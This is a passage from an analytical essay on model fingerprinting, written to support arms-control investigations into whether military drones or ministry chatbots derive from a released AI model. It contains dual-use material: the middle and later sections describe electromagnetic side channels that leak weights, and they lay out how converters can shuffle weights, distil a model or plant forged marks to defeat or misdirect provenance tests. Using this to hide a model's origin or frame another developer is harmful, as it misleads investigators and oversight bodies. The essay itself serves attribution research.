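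The second suspect is a targeting model that accepts only images and returns boxes labelled "tank" or "truck". Linnet answers questions in words, so the two have no common output to compare. The investigators would have to fine-tune Linnet on labelled aerial photographs to draw similar boxes, do the same with several unrelated models as controls, and then see which model's boxes most resemble the suspect's. They don't have the contractor's photographs, so their fine-tuning would only approximate the contractor's.

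Most test pictures would also be uninformative, because any good detector would get them right, as with a photograph of a tank in an open field. Suppose the converted Linnet agrees with the suspect on 960 of 1,000 pictures and an unrelated detector agrees with it on 950. By the formula above, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

The investigators would do better with pictures that have no clear answer, such as half-hidden vehicles or hay bales in poor light. But a shared mistake would not prove that two models have the same source. If the contractor's photographs included hay bales labelled as trucks, any model trained on them might make that mistake. Nikolić, Wu and their colleagues tested only language models, so their error rates are little help in estimating how often this approach would be wrong.

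The third suspect is a drone that investigators have seen only on video. They can't choose which images it receives, and they can see its movements but not its boxes. They also don't have its camera footage, so they can't run Linnet on the same images.

Suppose the video shows the drone passing over four vehicles and attacking the third, an air-defence launcher. The investigators reconstruct the scene as best they can, and their converted Linnet also picks the launcher. A model choosing at random would pick it a quarter of the time, and a model trained to prioritise air defences would pick it nearly every time, whether or not it came from Linnet. The investigators could learn about the contractor's priorities from more videos, but probably nothing about the source model. A person may also have been steering the drone, as with the Lancet footage.

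### Signals from the machine

A computer running a model also gives off unintended signals, such as its response time, its memory and power use, and a weak magnetic field. Security researchers call these side channels. They might help investigators identify the model on a locked device or on a server they can't query.

Total memory use is the least informative, because it mainly reflects a model's size and not who trained it.

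Timing is more informative. A chatbot sends its answer over the network in small pieces, and someone who intercepts the traffic can see when each piece arrives and how big it is, even if the text is encrypted. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) summarises such traffic in 176 statistics, including the length of bursts and pauses, and concludes that these statistics reliably distinguish between cloud language models.

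An intelligence service could in principle try this on the ministry's server without an informant. But the experiment compared known models and gave each the same prompt, whereas the service would never have recorded the ministry's model and couldn't see the questions it was answering. The assistant's timing would also depend on the ministry's hardware, so a Linnet derivative on a slow server might look quite unlike Linnet on a fast one.

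Magnetic signals are more relevant to a captured drone. Each layer of a network places different demands on the processor, so its power use changes as it moves from one layer to the next. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used a small sensor near a graphics processor to pick up a signal that closely followed these steps.

In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known image-recognition network designs on a Jetson Nano and recorded the electromagnetic radiation it gave off. Another neural network, trained on those recordings, could easily tell the designs apart. The Jetson Nano is an older computer from the same family as those Ukrainian specialists have repeatedly found in Russian drones.

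If investigators had a working V2U but couldn't extract its files, measurements like these might confirm the report that it uses YOLOv5. But they wouldn't show whether the V2U's engineers started from the published weights, because the processor would carry out the same steps for any model of that design.

To settle that, investigators would need to recover the weights themselves through the side channel. *BarraCUDA* (2023) claims in its full title that small graphics processors of this general kind "do leak" them, and *Kraken* (2026) presents electromagnetic attacks on neural networks from both close to the device and further away. If attacks like these can recover enough of the weights from a locked drone, investigators could again compare them directly with Linnet's, but they would still have to capture a drone with a working computer.

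## How much of the trace survives, and what would it take to remove it?

The contractor fine-tuned and quantized Linnet to get a working target detector onto a small computer, and probably wasn't trying to hide where the model came from. But both steps change nearly every weight, and either might erase the trace by accident. In tests on language models, the trace in the weights has nearly always survived such changes, but the trace in behaviour has usually been too faint to rely on.

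### Ordinary conversion

The broadest comparison is LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues. It includes seven released language models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights, along with models that other people made from them and posted on Hugging Face. Only 65 of its 149 entries have their own weights. The other 84 reuse the instruction-tuned models with different standing instructions, sampling settings or reference documents. Those 84 are useful for testing black-box methods, but methods that read weights can be tested on only the 65 distinct models.

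Shao and colleagues compared every entry with each of 13 possible sources. Two methods that read the weights without running the model did best. HuRef, which compares products of weight matrices, had an AUC of 0.994, and PDF, which compares the spread of attention weights in each layer, had 0.995. Two methods that need the weights and also run the model did worse. REEF, which compares internal signals, scored 0.896, and Gradient, which compares the direction in which further training would push the weights, scored 0.798. The four black-box methods scored between 0.58 and 0.71. The table breaks the AUC down by what had happened to the model.

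| Change | Models | HuRef | PDF | REEF | Gradient | Four black-box methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Fine-tuning of a small set of weights | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Quantization | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.74 |
| Merging (blending several models) | 9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Distillation | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.52–0.57 |

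Quantization rounds a model's weights, which barely changes the direction in which a list of weights points. Suppose a unit's weights follow a bell curve, and the contractor rounds each one to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values, the most that 4-bit storage allows. If those values cover four standard deviations either side of zero, the rounded list has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original. With 8 bits, the similarity is above 0.9999. Most of LeaFBench's quantized models use 4 bits, so the contractor's 8-bit version of Linnet should be easier to trace.

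The few errors by HuRef and PDF all involved one source, TinyLlama, the smallest of the seven. Both methods separated derivatives from unrelated models perfectly for the other 12 sources, but for TinyLlama their AUCs fell to 0.937 and 0.877. TinyLlama and its derivatives account for only 19 entries, so two or three badly scored models could cause this. If small models do turn out to be harder to trace, however, that would be a problem for anyone examining drones.

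The black-box results are poor even for quantized copies, which behave almost exactly like the originals. One reason is that released models often come in two versions, a base model that just continues text and an instruction-tuned model that answers questions, and the methods can do much worse when the source is the base model. TRAP, which searches for a prompt that makes the source give a particular answer, had an AUC of 0.839 when the source was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.545 when it was the base version. For Gemma 2-2B, another method scored 0.810 with the instruction-tuned version and 0.257 with the base version, where unrelated models usually looked more like the source than its real derivatives did. Shao and colleagues think the cause is that base models give more random and varied answers. An investigator questioning the ministry's assistant would therefore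 do better to compare it with the instruction-tuned Linnet, if one exists.

Shao and colleagues didn't include Nikolić and colleagues' word-matching test, so black-box methods may not be quite as weak as LeaFBench suggests.

### Longer training and smaller copies

In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure how a model's attention shifts when one word in a sentence changes, which requires white-box access. For example, they give a model "parallel lines never intersect" and then the same sentence with "always" in place of "never". At every layer, they record how much more or less the model attends from each word to each earlier word. They reduce each pattern of change to three numbers and repeat this for 60 sentence pairs on subjects such as code, medicine and economics. Two models get a high score if the same sentence pairs produce similar changes in both.

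They tested it on six models that other developers had made from Llama 2-7B with increasing amounts of further training. The table gives each model's similarity to Llama 2 (1 is a perfect match) rather than an AUC.

| Model | Further training, in tokens | Cosine similarity of the weights | HuRef | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
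| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.731 | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.511 | 0.989 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.986 |

The contractor's work belongs near the top of the table. Models that handle images typically turn each picture into a few hundred tokens, so one pass through 5,000 photographs would be a couple of million tokens, and even a hundred passes would use fewer tokens than Vicuna's training. The lower rows describe projects by large companies and research groups. Even a score of 0.5 is evidence of a link, since unrelated models score close to zero.

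A test must give low scores to unrelated models as well as high scores to real derivatives, because a method that gave every pair of models a 1 would survive any amount of retraining. REEF averaged 0.997 on these same six models, slightly higher than AttnDiff. But when Zeng and colleagues applied REEF to 90 pairs of unrelated models, the average similarity was 0.42 for models with 7 billion weights and 0.47 for those with 13 billion, and some pairs scored above 0.95. AttnDiff's results are much more reassuring, since Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated families score below 0.22.

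Zeng and colleagues deal with this by measuring how many standard deviations a derivative's score is above the average for unrelated models. If unrelated pairs average 40 percent with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a derivative that scores 90 percent is only two standard deviations above the average. If unrelated pairs average 0.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a derivative that scores 10 percent is 32 standard deviations above it.

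Zeng and colleagues ran harsher tests than LeaFBench's. Of their 60 derivatives, ten had gone through very long further training, ten were pruned, and ten were "upcycled", meaning a developer had turned one model into a larger one made of several parallel parts. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, PDF identified 75 percent of the derivatives, compared with 99 percent on LeaFBench. HuRef identified 87 percent, compared with 94 percent on LeaFBench, and missed half of the models with very long further training. Zeng and colleagues' own method, AWM, identified all 60 derivatives.

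The two teams got conflicting results with HuRef. Zeng and colleagues found that it couldn't distinguish Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics and coding versions from unrelated models. Shao and colleagues' benchmark, LeaFBench, includes the same mathematics version and a close relative of the coding one, but HuRef made no errors on the Qwen2.5-7B family in their tests. They had to adapt HuRef to the attention design that Qwen2.5 uses, which may explain the difference. A government relying on such a test would need to specify the exact software as well as the method.

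AWM's perfect record also includes some narrow margins. Most derivatives scored over 300 standard deviations above the unrelated pairs, but a Qwen2.5 coding model with 5.5 trillion tokens of further training scored 135, Llama 3.2-3B scored 106 and Llama 3.2-1B scored 12. Those scores correspond to similarities of about 38, 30 and just under 4 percent, compared with a high of 1.5 percent for unrelated pairs. Meta had pruned both Llama 3.2 models from one with 8 billion weights. If a contractor pruned Linnet even more heavily, its score might well fall below the highest score for an unrelated pair.

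Zhu and colleagues got better results on the same models. Their second test, which pairs up individual hidden units, identified which layers of the 8-billion-weight model Meta had used for the 1-billion-weight one. It can pick out single units that survived intact, whereas AWM averages over whole layers. An investigator with a badly cut-down model should probably try both tests.

Blending models also leaves the weights recognisable, mainly because people tend to blend closely related models. Zhang and colleagues tested a blend of three fine-tuned models and found that the cosine similarity between its weights and those of each ingredient was about 0.999. Had the three been unrelated and blended equally, each would have scored about 0.58, so they must have shared nearly all their weights before blending. An investigator can easily identify the family of such a blend, but will struggle to tell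 which members the converter used.

### What "distilled" means

HuRef and PDF both scored a perfect 1.00 on LeaFBench's distilled models, but those scores measure whether a student model still resembles the model it started as, not whether an investigator could identify its teacher. They are therefore consistent with the point that distillation passes on no weights. Shao and colleagues classified the students by starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B learned from the output of DeepSeek's R1, but it started as a copy of Qwen2.5-14B, and LeaFBench lists it as a derivative of Qwen. Another entry, listed under Mistral, started as Mistral-7B and, judging by its name, learned from one of DeepSeek's distilled models.

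The word is similarly confusing in the case of DistilGPT2, a smaller GPT-2 trained to imitate the original. Zhu and colleagues' second test matched the two models with a value of about 10⁻⁶³. The match was correct, since the paper lists the models as related. DistilGPT2 presumably began with some of GPT-2's layers.

If an informant says a ministry "distilled Linnet" to make a drone's model, investigators still need to know which weights the engineers started with. A weight comparison should find Linnet only if the engineers started with Linnet's own weights, perhaps after cutting out some layers.

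Imitation may leave a fainter trace in how a model works internally. Zhang and colleagues tested FuseLLM-7B, which combines three models by learning from their outputs instead of blending their weights. Its weights were almost identical to those of one of the three, Llama 2-7B, but had a similarity of 0.02 or less to those of the other two, OpenLLaMA and MPT. On AttnDiff, which compares how models work internally, FuseLLM-7B scored 0.996 against Llama 2, 0.795 against OpenLLaMA and 0.785 against MPT.

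Zhang and colleagues count this as a success, since their method recognised all three contributors. It is a problem for anyone trying to establish descent, because FuseLLM inherited no noticeable share of its weights from two of the models that AttnDiff matched it with. The two kinds of test might be useful together. If a drone's attention patterns resembled Linnet's but its weights didn't, imitation would be one explanation. An investigator would first have to check how much the student's starting model already resembled Linnet, and a student that started from random weights has no earlier model to check.

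For small drones, the most common case may be a student model trained from random weights. Instead of shrinking Linnet, the engineers could have it label a hundred thousand aerial photographs, correct the worst mistakes by hand, and train a small detector on the result. This would be a sensible way to save labelling work even if they didn't care about being traced, and it would leave none of Linnet's weights in the drone.

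### From language models to a drone's detector

None of these four studies tested an object detector or a model compiled for a small onboard computer. Whether their results carry over to these cases is mostly guesswork, though some of the guesses can be informed.

The main danger is that the contractor keeps only the part of Linnet that processes images and throws away the part that produces words. AWM recognised the image, video and sound models in its trial by comparing their language parts, so it would have nothing to compare. Developers also often take the image part from an earlier public model, so even a perfect match on that part might point to the earlier model and not to Linnet.

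Compiling probably does less harm to the trace. When the software merges a layer's scales into its weights, it multiplies all of a unit's weights by the same amount, which changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. As long as the scale is positive, the cosine similarity with the original stays at 1, apart from rounding. A private file format would be a bigger nuisance, because investigators would first have to work out where the compiled file stores the weights and in what order.

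A small detector also has fewer units per layer than a language model, but even one layer can provide strong evidence. Sixteen units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. If all 16 units in one layer of the drone's model still lined up with their counterparts in the released model, the odds of a coincidence would be one in 21 trillion under Zhu and colleagues' exact test. Retraining might disrupt that match, though. A small detector's original training is far shorter than a language model's, so a contractor can much more easily retrain it for just as long.

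Testing how much of the trace survives doesn't require a weapon. A researcher could fine-tune the published YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 weights on public aerial photographs, then quantize and compile the results. They could also train detectors from random starting weights and see which methods distinguish the two groups.

### Trying to remove the trace

A contractor who expects an investigation may alter the model more than ordinary conversion requires. The easiest approach is to shuffle or rescale the weights, which defeats Zhu and colleagues' exact test without changing the model's behaviour. AWM is more robust to such changes. Its creators applied four kinds separately to five well-known, otherwise unaltered models, and the similarity stayed at 100 percent in all 20 cases. They argue that someone converting a model has few other options, but this assumes that the person wants to preserve its behaviour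 closely. Someone who can accept a slightly different model has more options.

Hiding behaviour is much easier. In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues reported in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that they had largely or wholly defeated ten black-box fingerprinting schemes with little loss in the models' usefulness. Shao and colleagues add that evasion methods so far haven't combined a strong effect with a fast response. A delay could matter on a fast-moving drone, but officers using the ministry's assistant would hardly notice a short one. The informant's questions might therefore work only if the ministry hadn't prepared for them. These evasion methods don't affect a comparison of weights.

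The best evidence on removing a trace from the weights comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tried to fool their own second test. In Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2-7B, they replaced one layer's block of hidden units with a new block, twice as wide, whose weights started out random. They trained the new block to reproduce the old one's outputs until it stopped improving, then compared it with the corresponding block in Llama 2. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and every new block still matched. The p-value for the first was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

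This is surprising, because a new block contains none of the old one's weights. The new block probably rebuilt much the same units because that was the easiest way to reproduce the old block's complete output, which is thousands of numbers for every input. A student model trained only on another model's final answers is much less constrained to copy its internals, so this result doesn't mean that ordinary distillation leaves a match.

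The result is encouraging for investigators, but the converter in this trial was fairly weak, and Zhu and colleagues call it only "somewhat strong". Each run left 31 of the 32 blocks and all of the attention weights unchanged. If many layers changed together, they would no longer have to pass each other the same signals, so the match might fade, though the model might also get worse. The trial didn't test changing many layers together, and it didn't combine retraining with pruning or quantization, as a real conversion might.

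Shao and colleagues say evasion is underexplored. They suggest that someone might find a way to erase a trace selectively with little harm to the model, and warn that this would threaten every kind of fingerprinting. So the good record of weight comparisons comes mostly from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything, plus a few evasion attempts by people who had designed the tests.

Investigators have two advantages over anyone trying to hide a model's origin. First, the checks are quick enough that an investigator can run every published method, and the converter has to defeat them all. HuRef and PDF each took under 50 seconds to process four models on two ordinary graphics cards. Second, the converter has to finish before the drone flies. If someone publishes a better test years later, investigators can run it on the model they recovered, which the converter can no longer change.

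### The price of starting again

If developers train a model from scratch on their own data, it will contain no trace of Linnet. Removing the trace from a model built on Linnet is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less work than training from scratch.

Just training for longer seems to be poor value. A contractor who retrained Linnet for proportionally as long as Llemma's developers retrained Llama 2 would pay more than a third of the price of a new model, and investigators could still trace the result.

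The full price can be estimated with a common rule of thumb, which is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 2 had, this gives:

6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 10²³ operations

A processor that sustains 150 trillion operations a second would need about 180,000 hours, which would cost around $350,000 at $2 an hour. Developers now often train models of this size on ten times as much text, which would raise the cost to a few million dollars. These figures leave out the staff, the data and the failed attempts, which could easily cost more than the final training run.

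A cost of a few million dollars is usually enough to deter someone breaking a licence from removing the trace. A small team copies a model because it can't afford to make one or wants credit quickly, and every dollar it spends on hiding the copy reduces the saving. It also has to sell or publish the result, so users will notice if hiding the copy makes the model worse.

A few million dollars is very little for a state's weapons programme. A ministry may already have the computers and engineers, as well as combat footage that no company could buy. It can spend a year building a replacement while it keeps using a Linnet derivative. It can also accept a somewhat less accurate model if that makes an accusation harder to prove, because the people who use the weapon can't switch to another supplier.

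Copying saves even less, by a wide margin, when the model is a small detector. YOLOv8 Nano has over 2,000 times fewer weights than Linnet. A competent team with enough labelled pictures could probably train one from random weights on a single graphics card in a few days. Starting from the released weights mainly reduces the number of pictures the team needs. If a treaty made those weights a liability, a ministry could give them up without losing much.

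So far, though, states have had little reason to hide where their models came from. The makers of the experimental Molniyas didn't encrypt the computers, even though encryption is far cheaper than training a new model and would have hidden much more. Engineers in a war are usually short of time, and reusing a released model saves time. Smaller states and armed groups may also lack the data or skills to train a large model. Weight comparisons are therefore most likely to work on models adapted by people who are in a hurry, short of money or unaware that anyone will look.

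## How strong is a match as evidence, and can it be faked?

Suppose investigators recover the contractor's drone, read its model's weights and get a match with Linnet. Their confidence in the match should depend on both how often the test is wrong and how many other models could have been the source.

### Two hundred candidates

Say the drone's model came from one of 200 released models, and investigators have no reason to favour any of them. They compare it with all 200, using a test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. About two of the 199 wrong models will match by accident (199 × 0.01 = 1.99). The right one matches with a probability equal to the test's true-positive rate. For PDF, the best weight method on Shao and colleagues' benchmark, that rate is 0.992, so the chance that any given match is the true source is:

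0.992 / (0.992 + 1.99) ≈ 0.33

TRAP, the black-box method that catches the fewest derivatives at this threshold, has a true-positive rate of 0.227, and the chance is about 10 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of candidates and includes MET, another black-box method, which catches 36 percent of derivatives.

| Equally likely sources | PDF | MET | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
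| 2 | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 10 | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| 200 | 33% | 15% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 2% | 1% |

A match from a poor test can be quite good evidence if investigators have already narrowed the field to two models, though such a test will usually find nothing. If they pick candidates by trawling through a model library, even a match from a very good test is weak evidence. Ordinary facts can shorten the list of candidates a lot. For example, investigators can rule out every model released after the drone was built.

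The calculation also assumes the true source is on the list. If there is an even chance that the ministry trained its own model, a PDF match is right only about 20 percent of the time.

Benchmark scores tend to hide this. TRAP has a higher AUC than MET (0.712 against 0.654) but catches fewer derivatives when false accusations have to be rare. Accuracy, the share of all comparisons a test gets right, makes tests look even better. MET's accuracy is 89 percent, but a test that always answered "unrelated" would score about 86 percent, because by a rough count only about one in seven of the benchmark's comparisons involves related models.

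### What a tiny p-value adds

Investigators can avoid this problem by requiring much stronger matches. If they accept only p-values below one in a billion, they should expect about 0.0000002 accidental matches from the 199 wrong models, and only 0.002 even from two million. Zhu and colleagues' exact test gave real derivatives p-values far below one in a billion, so for those models the number of candidates hardly matters.

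Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report a method with even smaller p-values, which also made no errors on Shao and colleagues' benchmark. Like Zeng and colleagues' AWM, it compares the two models' embedding tables using the tokens they share, but it calculates the rotation that best lines up one table with the other. If the models have a common origin, that rotation should do almost nothing, or just put the columns in a different order. The method finds the closest reordering and scores the fit with a number t. With d columns, a perfect fit scores d, while a random rotation usually scores within a few units of zero against any one order. The p-value is then:

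p = d! × exp(−t² / 2)

The exponential is roughly the chance that a random rotation would fit one particular order that well. The factor d!, the number of possible orders, corrects for having searched all of them. With 4,096 columns, the formula gives a value below 1 only once t reaches about 245, or 6 percent of a perfect fit. At 10 percent of a perfect fit, p has more than 23,000 zeros after the decimal point.

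Such a number rules out one explanation, that two independent models matched by chance, and only under certain assumptions, so it shouldn't be taken literally.

The first assumption behind Zhang and Goldstein's argument is that the training method treats every direction in the model's internal space alike. Adam, a very common method, doesn't quite do that. They argue that it comes close enough, and they got strong results on models trained with it for trillions of tokens, but this is not a proof. Zhu and colleagues' exact test relies on a weaker assumption, that training treats every hidden unit alike.

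Both tests also assume that unrelated models started from different random numbers. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they began from the same random numbers, even if the developers then trained them separately. If Linnet's developer published its training code, a ministry that ran the code with the same "seed" (the setting that fixes the random numbers) might get Linnet's starting weights without downloading Linnet. The ministry's model could then match Linnet, although it had inherited nothing that Linnet learned. Training on the same data doesn't cause this problem, as Zhu and colleagues' two OLMo models showed.

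Finally, a match can be false because someone compared the wrong files. Suppose that in one comparison out of a thousand, a technician mixes up two folders and compares a released model with a copy of itself. The real false-positive rate is then at least one in a thousand, however small the p-value. With 200 candidates, a match would be right about 83 percent of the time. Improving the formula can't fix this, but a second laboratory can remove most of the doubt by starting again from the original storage.

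### Matches that are real but misleading

A match between two sets of weights can be genuine and still point to the wrong source, most often because of a shared ancestor. For example, NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a model that DeepSeek had made from a Qwen model. If NVIDIA hadn't documented this, an investigator who had only the Qwen model to compare would find a true match and miss DeepSeek's part. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will also match each other, even though neither descends from the other. To show that the drone's model came from Linnet, investigators would have to show that it is closer to Linnet than to any of Linnet's known relatives. Even then, they couldn't rule out an unpublished relative.

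A shared tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, is much weaker evidence than matching weights. It contains none of the model's weights, and anyone can copy a public one to save work. A different tokenizer doesn't rule out a shared origin either, since whoever adapted the model can replace the original tokenizer and retrain the affected rows of the embedding table.

Similar training data mostly causes errors in tests of behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their single-token answers, with an AUC of 0.971. At the threshold where its rates of false matches and missed matches are equal, both are 7.3 percent. With 200 equally likely candidates, that would produce about 15 false matches, and any one match would have only a 6 percent chance of being correct.

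One result in *One Token Is Enough* would have badly misled an investigator. NVIDIA discloses that it built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 from Meta's Llama 3.3, but the model's answers are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any version of Llama. The paper attributes this to heavy further training. The content of that training may also have contributed, since NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data.

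The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Palmyra's distance from Qwen3-235B was 0.141, almost the same as the 0.140 that typically separates two deployments of the same model. This looks like strong evidence that they are the same model, though *One Token Is Enough* treats it as a statistical finding, not an accusation, and notes that such anomalies can have innocent explanations. Outsiders who can only send questions to Palmyra can't check the match by comparing the two models' weights.

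Comparisons of internal signals can go wrong in a similar way. *FNF* (2026) and Tang and colleagues both found that a common measure of similarity between those signals gives high scores to clearly unrelated models.

### Four public accusations

According to Zhang and Goldstein, the accusers in the 2024 Llama3-V case showed the model rare inscriptions from oracle bones, which carry some of the oldest Chinese writing, and checked whether it gave the corresponding modern characters, as MiniCPM did. Few developers would think of teaching a model this, so it was a good test. By itself, it couldn't distinguish copied weights from copied training data or from training on MiniCPM's answers, but the team's admission made that distinction unnecessary.

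Huawei made no such admission. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused it of building Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The evidence is in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, in which Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the attention weights are spread in each layer of a model and plotted the results as a curve from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

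This is PDF, the method that did so well in the base-rate calculation, and it has the same weakness here. Each curve contains only one number per layer, so it can't show whether individual units correspond. Different models within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to shared methods and infrastructure, and Pangu's score was barely higher. But Huawei wasn't supposed to share Alibaba's methods, and the curves also agreed in the feed-forward layers, which the main method doesn't use. The evidence justified a closer look at the weights, but not the paper's confident talk of plagiarism.

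Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers' second piece of evidence was a copyright notice naming the Qwen team, which was still in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, 2025). The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but not that it reused any weights. Huawei had already said that it drew on open-source code, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. Neither side seems to have backed down, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that somebody later deleted the analysis from GitHub.

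A claim that the South Korean company Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, was discredited in three days. Upstage was competing in a government programme for models that Korean teams had trained from scratch. Seok-hyun Ko, head of the start-up Sionic AI, made the claim on 1 January 2026. His evidence was the LayerNorm weights, a short list of numbers in each layer that scale the signals passing through. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found a similarity of 96.8 percent in some sections.

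Those weights start at 1, and training usually leaves them positive and fairly close together, so almost any two lists of them have a high cosine similarity. For example, the lists (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Their correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting the average of 1 from every number, is −0.5.

Upstage called about 70 people to a briefing on 2 January and streamed it live. Digital Today reports that the company showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Upstage also said that because LayerNorm makes up only about 0.0004 percent of the model, the other 99.9996 percent was completely different. This doesn't follow, because Ko hadn't compared the rest. The training records were a much better answer. Ko apologised the next day for publishing before checking his findings further.

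His company, Sionic AI, then redid the analysis with proper controls in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Once the averages are removed, the correlation between Solar and GLM falls to about 0.01. The correlation between GLM and INTELLECT-3, a known derivative of it, is about 1.0. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to both, has a correlation of about 0.02 with each. Phi also scored 0.99 on the original measure, so a single comparison with an unrelated model would have stopped the accusation. Sionic AI adds that comparing LayerNorm weights can neither prove nor rule out that one model descends from another, and recommends methods that use more of the weights.

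Naver Cloud, another team in the same programme, lost its place over a real match. Developers found a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent between the part of its model that processes images and the same part of a Qwen model (Lee, 2026, *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*). Naver acknowledged using the Qwen component. The science ministry disqualified the company on 15 January, though it would have gone through on its scores alone (Asia Business Daily, 2026, *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation*). Naver accepted the decision (Digital Today, *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*).

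The match proved only that Naver had reused one component. Naver said that the component played a minimal part and that it had its own encoder, but too late for the ministry to consider this. Naver had not broken a licence. It was cut from the programme because teams were required to start from newly initialised weights, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains. An arms agreement would need an equally clear rule about components, because without one the parties could accept all the measurements and still dispute whether anyone had cheated.

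The innocent party in these disputes cleared itself by opening its records. A ministry accused over a drone might have equally good records but refuse to show them.

### Cisco's test on NVIDIA's models

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) took models whose descent NVIDIA had already documented and checked whether fingerprints agreed with the documents. Cisco sells AI security products and its partner VAIL makes one of the two methods, so both have a commercial interest in the answer. The design is still reasonable, and the researchers published the list of NVIDIA models.

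NVIDIA's Nemotron family is a good test case because some of its models started from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights and some from NVIDIA's own. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco's method uses the model's weights, and the count covers the nearest 15 of 184 models. VAIL's method runs the model on fixed inputs and uses the scores it gives every possible next token, which ordinary users don't see. Its count covers the nearest 100 of 1,159 models.

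| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Range | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 7–33% | 28.1% | 0–54% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 7–33% | 20.4% | 1–38% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0% | 3.9% | 0–18% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | | 14.9% | |

The averages fall in the expected order under both methods. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels 100,000 times, an ordering that clear almost never appeared. So traces of descent remain after further training and release under a new publisher's name.

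The ranges are more relevant to an accusation. Under Cisco's method, models built on Qwen have from one to five Qwen neighbours out of 15, and so do models built on NVIDIA's own weights. An investigator with a single model that had three Qwen neighbours couldn't tell from this count which group it belonged to. The count also ignores how close each neighbour is, and it includes a Nemotron model that descends from Qwen as an NVIDIA neighbour. Comparing the model directly with its suspected parent should work much better.

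VAIL's method also found more Qwen neighbours than expected around the models built on NVIDIA's own weights, while Cisco's didn't. Chang and colleagues suggest that training on Qwen's output may have changed those models' behaviour without giving them any Qwen weights, but they can't rule out differences between the two catalogues as the cause.

Under Cisco's own standard, similarity is never enough to declare that one model descends from another. That requires official documents naming the parent, a check of the saved models themselves, or an authoritative outside analysis. The standard counts formal distillation as descent, not just inherited weights. Cisco describes fingerprints as grounds for further inquiry, which seems about right for similarity scores like these but too cautious for a p-value from an exact test that two laboratories have repeated.

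### Planting someone else's mark

The errors discussed so far are honest mistakes, but a weapon's maker might also want investigators to find a match so that somebody else gets the blame.

Secret questions and answers are the easiest trace to plant. Russinovich and colleagues say that forging one of their marks requires fine-tuning, but someone adapting a model for a drone is already doing that. Once a forger has learned Linnet's ten questions and answers, perhaps because the developer published them to prove an earlier case, they can train them into an unrelated model. The answers will pass the hash check because they are Linnet's real answers. The one-in-22,000 chance of a false match covers only coincidence, so it doesn't rule out forgery.

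Russinovich and colleagues also propose settling ownership disputes in favor of whoever can show a mark on the earliest published version. This rule works when two developers claim the same model. Here nobody else is claiming the drone, and Linnet's developer did publish first, so the rule would make the forgery look more convincing.

A developer that has kept other sets of questions secret can expose such a forgery. If the drone answers the published set perfectly but none of the unpublished ones, someone has probably planted the answers, since ordinary fine-tuning should weaken all the sets by similar amounts. Investigators can also check whether the drone was built before the set was published, because nobody could have copied the set while it was still secret.

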